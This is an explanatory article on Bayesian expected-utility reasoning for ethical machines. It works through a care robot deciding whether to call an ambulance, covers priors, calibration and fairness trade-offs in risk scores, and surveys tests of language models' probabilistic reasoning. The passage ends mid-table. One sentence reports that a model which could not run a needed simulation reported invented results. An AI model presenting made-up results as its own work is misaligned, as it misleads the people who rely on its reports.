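# Choosing ethical actions by Bayesian prediction of their consequences

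## How Bayes's rule and expected utility lead from evidence to action

A Bayesian decision-maker holds beliefs as probabilities, revises them when evidence comes in, and picks the act whose predicted consequences are best on average. It revises its beliefs using Bayes's rule. Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English mathematician and theologian, proved a special case of the rule, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later gave the general form. The decision-maker then compares acts by their expected utility, which is an average of how good or bad the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable they are. Economists, doctors and engineers use the two together for decisions with no special moral content. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build machines that act acceptably towards people, have proposed using them for moral decisions too.

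A machine rarely knows for certain what its actions will cause, and an instruction such as "prevent harm" gives it little guidance until someone decides how probable the harm must be before the machine intervenes. The Bayesian method is appealing because it answers that question with a short calculation that anyone can check.

### A robot, a stroke and an ambulance

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly person at home. Its camera detects a drooping mouth and its microphone picks up slurred speech. Both can be signs of a stroke. The robot can call an ambulance or wait. The numbers that follow are illustrative and may not be medically accurate.

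Before the signs appear, the robot assigns a 1% probability to a stroke. This is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The signs appear in 90% of strokes. They also appear in 9% of cases without a stroke, because tiredness, a dental injection or a bad camera angle can look much the same. Each of these percentages is a *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

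Of 10,000 such mornings, 100 involve a stroke, and the signs appear on 90 of them. The other 9,900 involve no stroke, and the signs appear on 891 of those. So the robot detects the signs on 981 mornings, and 90 of those involve a stroke. That is about 9.2%, the *posterior*, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

The figure is this low because strokes are so rare here that false alarms far outnumber true ones, even though only a few healthy mornings in a hundred produce a false alarm. Many people expect a much higher figure because the signs appear in 90% of strokes, but that is the probability of the signs given a stroke, and the robot needs the probability of a stroke given the signs.

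Bayes's rule does the same count in general form:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis (a stroke), E is the evidence (the signs), and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood of the evidence under the hypothesis, and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. It equals P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H). In the example, P(E) is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0981, and the posterior is 0.009 / 0.0981, or 0.092.

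### From a probability to a decision

To decide what to do, the robot needs values as well as the 9.2% probability. A *utility* is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is, and the robot's designer has chosen four utilities.

| | Stroke | No stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | −20 | −2 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

An untreated stroke is the worst outcome. A stroke with an ambulance on its way is still bad, though much less so. A needless call wastes the crew's time and upsets the resident, which costs 2. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act:

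EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, E) × U(o)

In this formula, a is an act the machine could perform, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a, E) is the probability of that outcome if the machine performs a, given the evidence E, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The sign Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". The rule is to perform the act with the highest total.

At the prior of 1%, before any signs, calling has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−20) + 0.99 × (−2) = −2.18, and waiting has 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 0 = −1. Waiting is better, which fits common sense, because otherwise the robot would call an ambulance every morning. At the posterior of 9.2%, calling comes to about −3.7 and waiting to about −9.2, so the robot should call.

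The better choice changes from waiting to calling at a probability between 1% and 9.2%. If p is the probability of a stroke, calling has an expected utility of −20p − 2(1 − p), or −2 − 18p, and waiting has an expected utility of −100p. Calling is better when −2 − 18p is greater than −100p, which means 82p is greater than 2. The *action threshold*, the probability above which acting has a higher expected utility than not acting, is therefore 2/82, or about 2.4%.

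That fraction comes from two differences in utility. Compared with waiting, a needless call lowers utility by 2, and a call during a stroke raises it by 80, from −100 to −20. If c is the utility lost by acting needlessly and b is the utility gained by acting when the danger is real, the threshold is c / (b + c). It depends only on the ratio between c and b, so doubling every utility in the table would not change it.

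The robot is therefore right to call the ambulance for a possible stroke, even though it calculates about a 91% chance that the call is needless. Ten needless calls lose 20 units of utility in total, while one timely call gains 80, so a person who saw ten such calls come to nothing would be wrong to conclude that the robot was faulty.

A robot could instead decide what to believe first and then act only on that belief. If it treats a stroke as real only when the probability is above 50%, these signs alone will never lead it to call, and all 100 strokes in the 10,000 mornings will go untreated. Its average result is −1 a morning. The robot that calls whenever the signs appear misses 10 strokes and makes 891 needless calls, averaging about −0.46. A robot that called every morning would average −2.18.

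The threshold is low because of these particular stakes. If a needless call did 80 units of harm, as much as a timely call does good, the threshold would rise to 50%. Criminal courts similarly set a high threshold, proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is a grave harm in itself.

Evidence usually arrives in pieces, and the posterior from one piece serves as the prior for the next. Suppose the robot asks the resident to repeat a sentence and the resident does so clearly. Among people with these signs, this happens in 15% of strokes and 95% of other cases. Applying Bayes's rule again lowers the probability of a stroke from 9.2% to about 1.6%, which is below the threshold, so the robot should wait. The likelihoods for the spoken sentence have to be the ones that hold among people who already show the signs, because slurred speech and trouble repeating a sentence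 tend to occur together. A robot that treated them as independent evidence would count much of the same information twice.

The other complication is that machines usually have more than two options. Suppose the robot can also telephone the resident's daughter, who lives nearby, with a utility of −40 if there is a stroke (she gets help, but later) and −1 if there is not. Telephoning then has the highest expected utility when the probability of a stroke is between about 1.6% and 4.8%, and calling the ambulance is best only above 4.8%. The threshold for an act depends on what else the machine can do. If a designer leaves out a sensible, less drastic option, the robot will choose the drastic one at too low a probability.

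### Probabilities, values and the rule of choice

The robot's calculation depends on the probabilities, the values and the rule that turns them into a choice. Any one of these can be wrong while the other two are sound.

A robot that misjudges the probability of the evidence can choose the wrong action even when its values and its way of choosing are sound. If the signs appear in 45% of cases without a stroke, perhaps because this resident's speech has been slurred for years, the true posterior is about 2%, below the threshold. A robot that still uses 9% will call when it should wait.

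The values can be wrong even when the probabilities are right. A hospital administrator who worries about crowded emergency rooms might assign a needless call a value of −10. The threshold then becomes 10/90, or 11%, and the robot stands by because the probability of danger is 9.2%, even if that estimate is perfectly accurate. However, the penalty for a needless call can rise from 2 to about 8 before the decision changes, so the designer only needs a figure that is right to within a factor of four. When the posterior is close to the threshold, small disagreements over values can change the decision.

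The rule of choice is easier to overlook. Someone could accept every number in the example and still reject maximising expected utility, and a robot with the same beliefs and values can behave differently under another rule. If it avoided the worst possible outcome, it would call at any probability above zero, because the worst result of calling is −20 and the worst result of waiting is −100. If it acted on the most probable hypothesis, it would wait at 9.2%.

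A family that learns that the robot stood by during a stroke cannot tell from that alone whether it underestimated the danger, gave too much weight to avoiding needless calls, or followed a bad rule. An engineer can find out by inspecting the robot if the designer has kept these three inputs separate, which is an advantage over a system that maps camera images straight to actions. The separation also helps in sorting out arguments about the method. Someone can object to the robot's prior without objecting to maximising expected utility, and a more accurate stroke detector will not satisfy someone who thinks that the resident has a right to refuse the ambulance.

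### From rational choice to ethical machines

The modern version of the idea began as a theory of rational choice. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed in the 1920s to measure people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept, which combined belief and value in a single account of action. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the theory its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities.

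Savage's result requires preferences to be consistent but does not otherwise restrict their content, so a careful burglar can maximise expected utility. An ethical method based on the theory must also specify whose good the utilities measure. The most familiar answer is the utilitarian one, which adds together everybody's good.

In *Ethical machines* (1986), I. J. Good, a British statistician and early advocate of Bayesian methods, imagined a machine that would read what people have written about ethics, infer a consistent framework from it and work out the practical consequences. He guessed that an ultra-intelligent machine, one far beyond any human in intellect, would settle on Bayesian utilitarianism and maximise expected utility. (The date comes from a bibliography that places the essay in Donald Michie's collection *On Machine Intelligence*; the essay is probably a few years older.)

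Good thought the best-known alternative, the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, was a useful start but too qualitative for problems such as how to share out scarce resources. The stroke example supports his criticism. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, but it contains no numbers. Read strictly, it would require sending the ambulance at a probability of 1%, or even 0.01%.

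Good also listed problems that such a machine would still have to solve: how to compare one person's utility with another's, how much weight to give future generations, and what moral value to assign to other living things. He thought people could build the machine before solving these problems, since it could derive principles by analysing human behaviour and moral discussion. The proposal depends heavily on that step, because a machine could follow Savage's theory completely and still count only its owner's welfare. It would have to derive utilitarianism from the moral material it had read, and people who read the same material have not all become utilitarians.

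### How often anyone has built one

Few researchers have taken up the full method. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases for papers that implement an ethical machine or describe one in enough detail to build it. They ended with 49 papers on 48 machines, the latest from 2018, and classified each by its ethical theory and its technology. Bayesian approaches, on their definition, "rely on prior knowledge to compute the likelihood of an event", and the machine can then act on the prediction. ("Likelihood" has its everyday sense in that phrase; in the terms of the stroke example, the machine computes a posterior.)

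Only three entries in their table of technologies are listed under Bayes's rule. Cloos (2005) designed Utilibot, a service robot for the home. Lindner and co-authors (2017) wrote HERA, a software library for machines that judge acts by several ethical principles. Armstrong (2015) proposed a way for a machine to take on new values without its existing ones interfering. All three combine Bayes's rule with another technique. Cloos uses Markov models, which describe chains of events where each step depends only on the one before. Lindner and co-authors use explicit rules, and Armstrong uses optimisation.

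The evidence that these systems work is thin. In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues found no evaluation in the papers by Cloos and by Lindner and co-authors, and a logical proof in Armstrong's. Only Lindner and co-authors published their code. In their summary, Tolmeijer and colleagues liken the description of Utilibot to "a realistic thought experiment". The evaluation of these systems is slightly worse than is usual in the field, where more than half of the surveyed papers offered either an informal evaluation or none.

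Nine of the papers in the survey are purely consequentialist, meaning that their machines judge acts by outcomes alone, but only those by Cloos and Armstrong use Bayes's rule. A lack of interest in consequences therefore probably doesn't explain why so few papers use the rule. The other consequentialist machines mostly get their predictions in some other way. Jeremy, an early program by Anderson and co-authors, is named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. As Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Computational Machine Ethics*, the user types in how much pleasure or displeasure each act would bring each person and how likely that is, and the program picks the act with the greatest net pleasure. A home robot by Van Dang and co-authors gives each act a score between −5 and 5 under each of Asimov's laws and adds up the scores. Such machines do the second half of the stroke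 calculation and rely on a person or a stored table for the first half.

Three is still probably an undercount. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify a system by Abel and co-authors as reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from rewards and punishments, but it also uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for agents that cannot see the state of the world directly. Such an agent normally keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it by Bayes's rule, much as the care robot does. The survey also left out purely theoretical work and included only one paper when an author had described similar systems several times.

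Later surveys have not produced a better count of Bayesian systems. Zhong and colleagues sort the field by where a machine's ethical guidance comes from, how it decides and how researchers evaluate it, but their scheme has no heading for Bayesian or probabilistic methods. They list the work of Cloos and of Lindner and co-authors under act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. Their survey shows that consequence-based machines are popular, perhaps the most popular kind, but not how many of them estimate their own probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) describes the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues as the only systematic review in machine ethics up to that point. Krah and Tröschel (2026) have since published an updated survey of implementations, *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*.

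## Where the probabilities come from

The care robot in the stroke example starts from a 1% probability of a stroke, which its designer has to supply. Suppose another designer builds the same robot with a prior of 0.1%. When the resident's mouth droops and speech slurs, Bayes's rule gives this robot a posterior of about 1%. That is below the action threshold of 2.4%, so it waits, while the robot with the 1% prior calls an ambulance. Both robots have the same evidence and utilities, so the difference in their priors determines whether a resident who is having a stroke gets help.

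With these likelihoods and utilities, the decision changes at a prior of about 0.25%, or one stroke in 400 such mornings. The designer therefore does not need an exact prior, but does need good grounds for placing it above or below that threshold.

### Which priors are permissible

Bayesians generally require probabilities to be coherent, which means at least that none is negative and that the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives add up to 1. The best-known argument for this is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent who is 75% confident in a statement and 30% confident in its denial. This agent should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. The two bets together cost $105 and return $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call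 such a set of bets a Dutch book. Coherence cannot settle the disagreement between the two robots, though, because each robot's probabilities add up to 100% (1% and 99% for one, 0.1% and 99.9% for the other).

Subjective Bayesians think that any coherent prior is permissible. Critics usually object that this permits far too much, including priors that prevent an agent from ever learning a general pattern, however much data it sees. The objection is more pressing for a machine that makes moral decisions. A designer who dislikes false alarms could choose a prior of 0.01%, and a strict subjective Bayesian would not object to that probability. Subjective Bayesians reply that people start with different background knowledge, so they should not all be required to hold the same opinion from the start.

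Many of them also accept the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) uses this rule to separate moderate subjective Bayesians, who accept it, from radical ones, who do not. The rule would determine what probability the robot should assign to a stroke if this particular resident's chance of having one were known, but the robot's designer knows only how often other people have had strokes.

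Objective Bayesians also require impartiality. Under their Principle of Indifference, an agent must give two possibilities the same probability when the evidence favours neither, so each face of an unfamiliar die gets one in six. A designer who applied this carelessly to the care robot might split the probability evenly between "stroke" and "no stroke". The prior for a stroke would then be 50%, and the robot would call an ambulance every morning before any signs appeared. If the designer instead listed a stroke, tiredness, a dental injection and a bad camera angle as the possible explanations of the signs, a stroke would get 25%.

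The philosophical version of this problem involves a square whose sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If every length is equally probable, the chance that the side is shorter than 2 centimetres is one in three. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and a side shorter than 2 gives an area below 4. If every area is equally probable, the chance is therefore three in fifteen, or one in five. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes developed a method that requires the answer to stay the same under a change of units or coordinates, and it gives one in two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders say the error is in the inputs, because a person who judges the evidence to be neutral both between lengths and between areas has made a mistake somewhere.

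For the care robot, an objective Bayesian would say that the principle does not apply in its simple form, because medical records count against a prior of 50%. A subjective Bayesian who knew the records would normally use them too. With a common illness, the practical disagreement is mainly about which records to use. The two schools differ most when there are almost no records, and some philosophers then prefer a range of probabilities to a single number.

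### Choosing a reference class

The resident might be an 84-year-old woman who takes blood-pressure tablets, had a minor stroke two years ago and walks every day. Women of 84, people with a previous stroke and people who walk daily have different stroke rates, and she belongs to all three groups. The question of which group's rate should be used as her probability of a stroke is known in philosophy as the reference class problem.

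The choice of reference group can change a probability a great deal. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats a well-known example about breast cancer screening for women over 40. Mammograms detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women have cancer, so a woman who tests positive once has about a 7% chance of having it. The 1% is the rate among all women screened. If 5% of the women with a certain family history have cancer, one of them who tests positive on the same test has about a 30% chance of having it.

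Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. People in a narrower class resemble the resident more closely, but there are fewer of them. If the designer finds 40 women just like the resident and none of them has had a stroke, the observed rate is 0%. A robot that used this rate as its prior would never call an ambulance for a stroke, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the probability of a stroke would stay at zero whatever symptoms the robot observed.

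Statisticians often combine data from the broad and narrow classes. Suppose the designer gives the general rate of 1% the same weight as 10 strokes observed in 1,000 mornings. Records from people like the resident show 5 strokes in 200 mornings, or 2.5%. Adding the two gives 15 strokes in 1,200 mornings, a prior of 1.25%. The narrow class counts for more as its records accumulate. The designer still has to choose the weight of the general rate, and a designer who thinks the resident is very unlike the general population will choose a smaller one.

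### Why eventual agreement does not help an agent that must act now

Some theorems support subjective Bayesians' tolerance of different priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one of the first in 1962. Roughly, these theorems show that under certain conditions, two coherent agents who keep receiving the same evidence must each be certain that their opinions will merge in the long run. One condition is that the agents broadly agree about what is possible, since an agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never learn that it is true.

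The odds of a stroke are its probability divided by the probability of no stroke. Drooping and slurring are ten times as probable with a stroke as without one, so together they multiply each of the two care robots' odds by ten. Suppose further signs arrive, each independent of the others and equally strong. After two pieces of evidence the robots' posteriors are about 50% and 9%, after three they are 91% and 50%, and after four they are 99% and 91%. The posteriors get closer, but the robot with the lower prior is always one piece of evidence behind. It will also call the ambulance, at the second piece, but if that piece takes two hours to appear, the resident may have suffered permanent brain damage by then.

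The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the same worry in general form, that the long run may be too long. A stroke is also a single event in a person's life, and it may be too late to decide anything by the time the evidence is overwhelming. Asking for more evidence is sometimes the right act, but any harm from waiting for it lowers the expected utility of waiting, as harm does for any other act.

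Convergence is more useful to the designer than to the robot. A designer who runs thousands of robots for several years can test their calibration by comparing their probabilities with what happened, and can correct the prior before the next resident falls ill.

### Calibrated and informative forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each forecast which of 1,000 care-home residents will fall next month, and 100 residents fall.

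| Forecaster | Stated probability | Residents | Falls | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Ben | 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Ben | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Cleo | 1% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Cleo | 60% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but she gives everyone the same probability of falling, so her forecasts don't help decide whom to protect. Ben is equally well calibrated, and his forecasts are much more useful. If a nurse's visit is worth making when the probability is above 20%, a nurse using Ana's forecasts would visit no one, while a nurse using Ben's would visit 200 people, 60 of whom would otherwise fall. Cleo picks out the same 200 people as Ben, but her probabilities are too extreme. If a cheap alarm mat is worth installing above 3%, 800 residents would go without one under her forecasts, and 40 of them would fall.

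The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Ben scores 0.080, Ana 0.090 and Cleo 0.099. Cleo knows more than Ana but scores worse, because her exaggeration raises her score by more than her knowledge lowers it. An engineer with Cleo's records could turn her forecasts into Ben's by replacing every 60% with 30% and every 1% with 5%. The engineer could not improve Ana's forecasts this way, because Ana does not distinguish between residents.

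### Base rates about groups of people

Few people object when a robot uses a person's age to estimate their risk of a stroke. Using a group's crime rate to judge one of its members is more controversial, and even a machine that ignores group membership can cause problems if the groups have different base rates.

Suppose a test predicts which defendants will commit another crime. In each of two groups, it gives a positive result for 80% of those who would reoffend and 20% of those who would not. Half of the people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 20% in the second. Of 1,000 people in the first group, 400 of the 500 future reoffenders test positive, as do 100 of the 500 others, so 80% of positive results are correct. Of 1,000 people in the second group, 160 of the 200 future reoffenders test positive, as do 160 of the 800 others, so only 50% of positive results are correct.

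A Bayesian machine that knows the base rates assigns a probability of 80% after a positive result in the higher-rate group and 50% in the lower-rate group. After a negative result, it assigns 20% and about 6%. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both groups. However, people who would not reoffend get an average score of 32% in the higher-rate group and about 15% in the lower-rate group, because of what other members of their group do.

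Kleinberg and co-authors (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that better design cannot generally remove this conflict. They considered three conditions: that scores are calibrated in each group, that people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who will reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, r. Let x be the average score of those who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will. Then

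(1 − r)x + ry = r

and so x / (1 − y) = r / (1 − r), as long as y is below 1. If x and y are the same in both groups, r must be the same too. The only other way to satisfy all three conditions is perfect prediction, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar result for tools that predict reoffending. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose positive results are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have the same error rates in both. In the example, suppose the tool detects 80% of future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. It then wrongly flags 40 of the 800 people in the lower-rate group who would not reoffend, or 5%, compared with 20% in the higher-rate group.

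This helps to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to have been labelled high-risk than white defendants who also did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same probability of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both sides could be right about the numbers, but because the recorded reoffending rates of the two groups differed, an imperfect score could not have met both sides' standards of fairness.

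A court cannot settle by mathematics alone which condition to give up. A judge who reads "60%" needs the number to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is a strong reason to insist on calibration. A defendant who would not have reoffended can fairly complain of facing a higher risk of detention because of other people's behaviour. The base rates may also be inaccurate. Courts usually count new arrests, and if the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, arrests will exaggerate the difference in crime.

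Maximising expected utility does not avoid the problem. If the utilities are the same for everyone, the machine acts whenever a person's posterior probability passes the same threshold. With a threshold of 60% in the example, it would detain nobody in the lower-rate group and everyone who tests positive in the higher-rate group, including a fifth of the people in that group who would never have reoffended. A designer who finds this unacceptable can put a value on equal treatment or limit what the machine may do, but changing the probabilities would only make them inaccurate. Better evidence about individuals also helps, because the conflict shrinks as predictions approach certainty.

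The quality of the evidence can differ between groups. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that people in groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that selects the people with the highest scores is likely to pick too few from those groups. If a care robot's microphone works poorly with a resident's accent, slurred speech will raise the robot's estimate of the probability of a stroke only slightly. The robot could be well calibrated for people with that accent and still leave more of their strokes untreated, much as Ana's forecasts would.

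### Whether moral stakes should change a belief

In the 1990s a woman at a private club in Washington mistook the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the club, for one of the staff and asked him to fetch her coat. If 90% of the black men in the building that evening had worked there, her belief would have been probable on her evidence. Many people think that she wronged him even so, and philosophers disagree about where she went wrong.

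Philosophie.ch (2022) sets out four answers. On the action view, she should have believed that Franklin was staff but not acted on it. Pragmatists agree that her evidence supported the belief but think that morally she should not have held it. A third view is that statistics about a group never justify an outright belief about one of its members. Defenders of moral encroachment say that the moral stakes made the belief unjustified, because a belief needs more evidence if it might wrong someone. Gardiner explains in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* that this view contradicts evidentialism, which holds that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified.

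The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger gives one of the better arguments for caution. When many people rely on the same generalisation about a group, its members suffer a disproportionate share of the resulting mistakes. A black member of the club could suffer the same insult every week, even though each guest might make the error only once in a lifetime. Others point out that an unjust society produces some of the evidence. If a club has few black members because it used to exclude them, a guest who relies on the resulting statistics adds to the harm of that exclusion.

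The main argument against moral encroachment is that the wish for fairness does not change the facts. In 2011 the philosopher Tamar Gendler argued that in a society structured by race, where crime rates differ between racial groups, a person apparently cannot be both perfectly rational and fair. She called this the "sad conclusion", and *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* tries to rebut it. Ross notes that people seem able to use unfavourable statistics rationally to judge that one person is more likely than another to have done something, and to adjust their behaviour accordingly. A theory that forbids believing outright that the person did it, but permits this comparison, leaves much of the unequal treatment in place.

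The dispute changes for a Bayesian machine because it can act without forming an outright belief. Suppose a robot at the club is looking for someone to fetch a coat. It gains 1 unit of utility if it asks a staff member, and loses 20 if it insults a club member by asking. It should therefore ask only if the probability that the person is staff exceeds 20/21, or about 95%, so at 90% it should not ask. The moral stakes change what the robot does without changing its probability. This is close to the action view, and it gives defenders of moral encroachment most of what they want in practice, provided the designer counts the harm of repeated insults.

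Lowering the probability as well would count the same harm twice. It would also cause mistakes in other decisions that use the same probability. During a fire, the robot might use it to find someone who knows where the emergency exits are, and an artificially low number would put people in danger. Some defenders of moral encroachment apply it to probabilities, and some argue that the stakes can also reduce the evidence a belief needs. For example, less evidence might be needed to believe a patient who reports pain and belongs to a group whose pain doctors have often ignored. A machine can handle that case with a low threshold for treatment.

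Utilities do not address the objection that the 90% probability wrongs Franklin even if nobody ever acts on it. But a machine's probability is rarely private. If the robot displays "90% staff" to a security guard, the display is an act with consequences, and the designer can evaluate it like any other act.

Language models also appear to use group statistics while disapproving of people who do. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate whether a man or a woman was the pilot rather than the flight attendant, before and after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. Each model later rated a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had performed surgery. The ratings were for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence,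 each on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, while people in an earlier study gave median ratings of 3 to 4.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks. In a separate experiment about doctors and nurses, the models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who has performed it must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and the person's statement is false. The models' real error was to treat a rare event as impossible, the same error as giving a stroke a prior of zero.

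### How well language models handle probabilities

A designer could ask a language model for the prior and the likelihoods, or have it do the whole update. Whether that is wise depends on how well the model revises probabilities by Bayes's rule and how closely its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies of events.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested the first with a game about booking flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the 624 simulated users had different preferences, which the model had to infer. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that began with every set of preferences equally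 probable and updated exactly by Bayes's rule. After five rounds, it chose correctly 81% of the time on new flights. Eight language models scored between 37% and 58%, where guessing would give 33%, and human participants scored 47%.

Most of the models learned little after the first round, even when they were given 30 rounds or told to reason step by step. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its early mistakes, which raised the models' final accuracy from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the correct answers alone raised it only to 53–62%, probably because a teacher who always knows the answer never shows how to act while unsure. The improvement carried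 over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products.

Later tests suggest that newer models need less special training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger, more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes's rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify a protein from up to six experiments, using invented facts about fictional proteins so that the models could not rely on memory. When the models had to answer immediately, their final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian program. Modern models came very close to the correct posterior when they could reason first.

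Filbry and colleagues also made a harder version with no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported invented results. Once the researchers let it write and run code, it matched the Bayesian program. A care robot should therefore probably pass the arithmetic to ordinary software, which engineers can also check more easily.

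Even good updates can be inconsistent over time. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that three models gave for related future events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the cases were inconsistent for almost every model and type of test. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, models' updates became less Bayesian as the rounds went on. A robot that looks after someone for years would need to store its probabilities outside the conversation.

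*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Given a series of 100 coin flips, smaller models changed their predictions too little and larger ones often became too confident. A second, medical task used simulated patients who exaggerated or played down their symptoms. Larger models were better at recognising how a patient communicated, but this did not reliably improve their estimates of urgency, and their judgements were worse when they took part in the conversation than when they only read it. This is worrying for the care robot because its resident may well insist that nothing is wrong.

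The results on calibration are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and asked how confident they were. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% is calibrated but uninformative, and has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 0.367. The score rewards correct answers as well as calibrated confidence, so part of the leaders' advantage may come from answering more questions correctly.

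Stated probabilities are much less accurate on harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometry. Its estimates averaged about 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% every time. Its confidence was still informative, much as Cleo's was. It solved 5% of the problems it rated between 50% and 69%, but three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%.

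*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) likewise found that all six models it tested were overconfident when they predicted dates and yes-or-no outcomes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six companies stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of their 167 wrong answers. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong at 90% confidence, but these models were right far less often than their stated confidence implied. Calibration was better for football in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), where the averaged forecasts of seven models roughly matched the frequencies of wins, draws and losses.

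A model's calibration on football or mathematics is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on strokes. The designer has to test it on strokes and can then correct its probabilities, as the engineer could with Cleo's. Strokes are rare, so one household will not provide enough cases even over many years. The designer will have to pool records from many homes and decide which residents are similar enough to include.

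## Predicting what an act will cause

To choose between calling an ambulance and waiting, the care robot needed the probability of each outcome given each act. Its designer kept this simple by assuming that the resident could be in one of two conditions and that each combination of condition and act led to one outcome. A robot that also mops floors and makes tea has to predict outcomes from dozens of facts that affect one another, such as whether the floor is wet, whether the resident is awake and how steady she is on her feet.

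The usual tool for predicting an act's effects is a *Bayesian network*, a graph of variables and arrows in which each variable has a probability table that depends only on the variables pointing to it. The arrows must not form a loop. If the designer draws them from causes to effects, the robot can also use the network to predict what will happen when it changes something itself.

### A trolley problem with eight variables

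Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, models the trolley problem as a network of eight true-or-false variables. In this problem, a runaway trolley will hit one group of people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards another group.

| Variable | Meaning | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | It is a public holiday | none |
| x2 | It is raining | none |
| x3 | At least two operators are at work | x1 |
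| x4 | The operators are stressed | x1, x2, x3 |
| x5 | There is a runaway trolley | x3, x4 |
| x6 | Someone pulls the lever | x5 |
| x7 | The trolley is heading for the first group | x6 |
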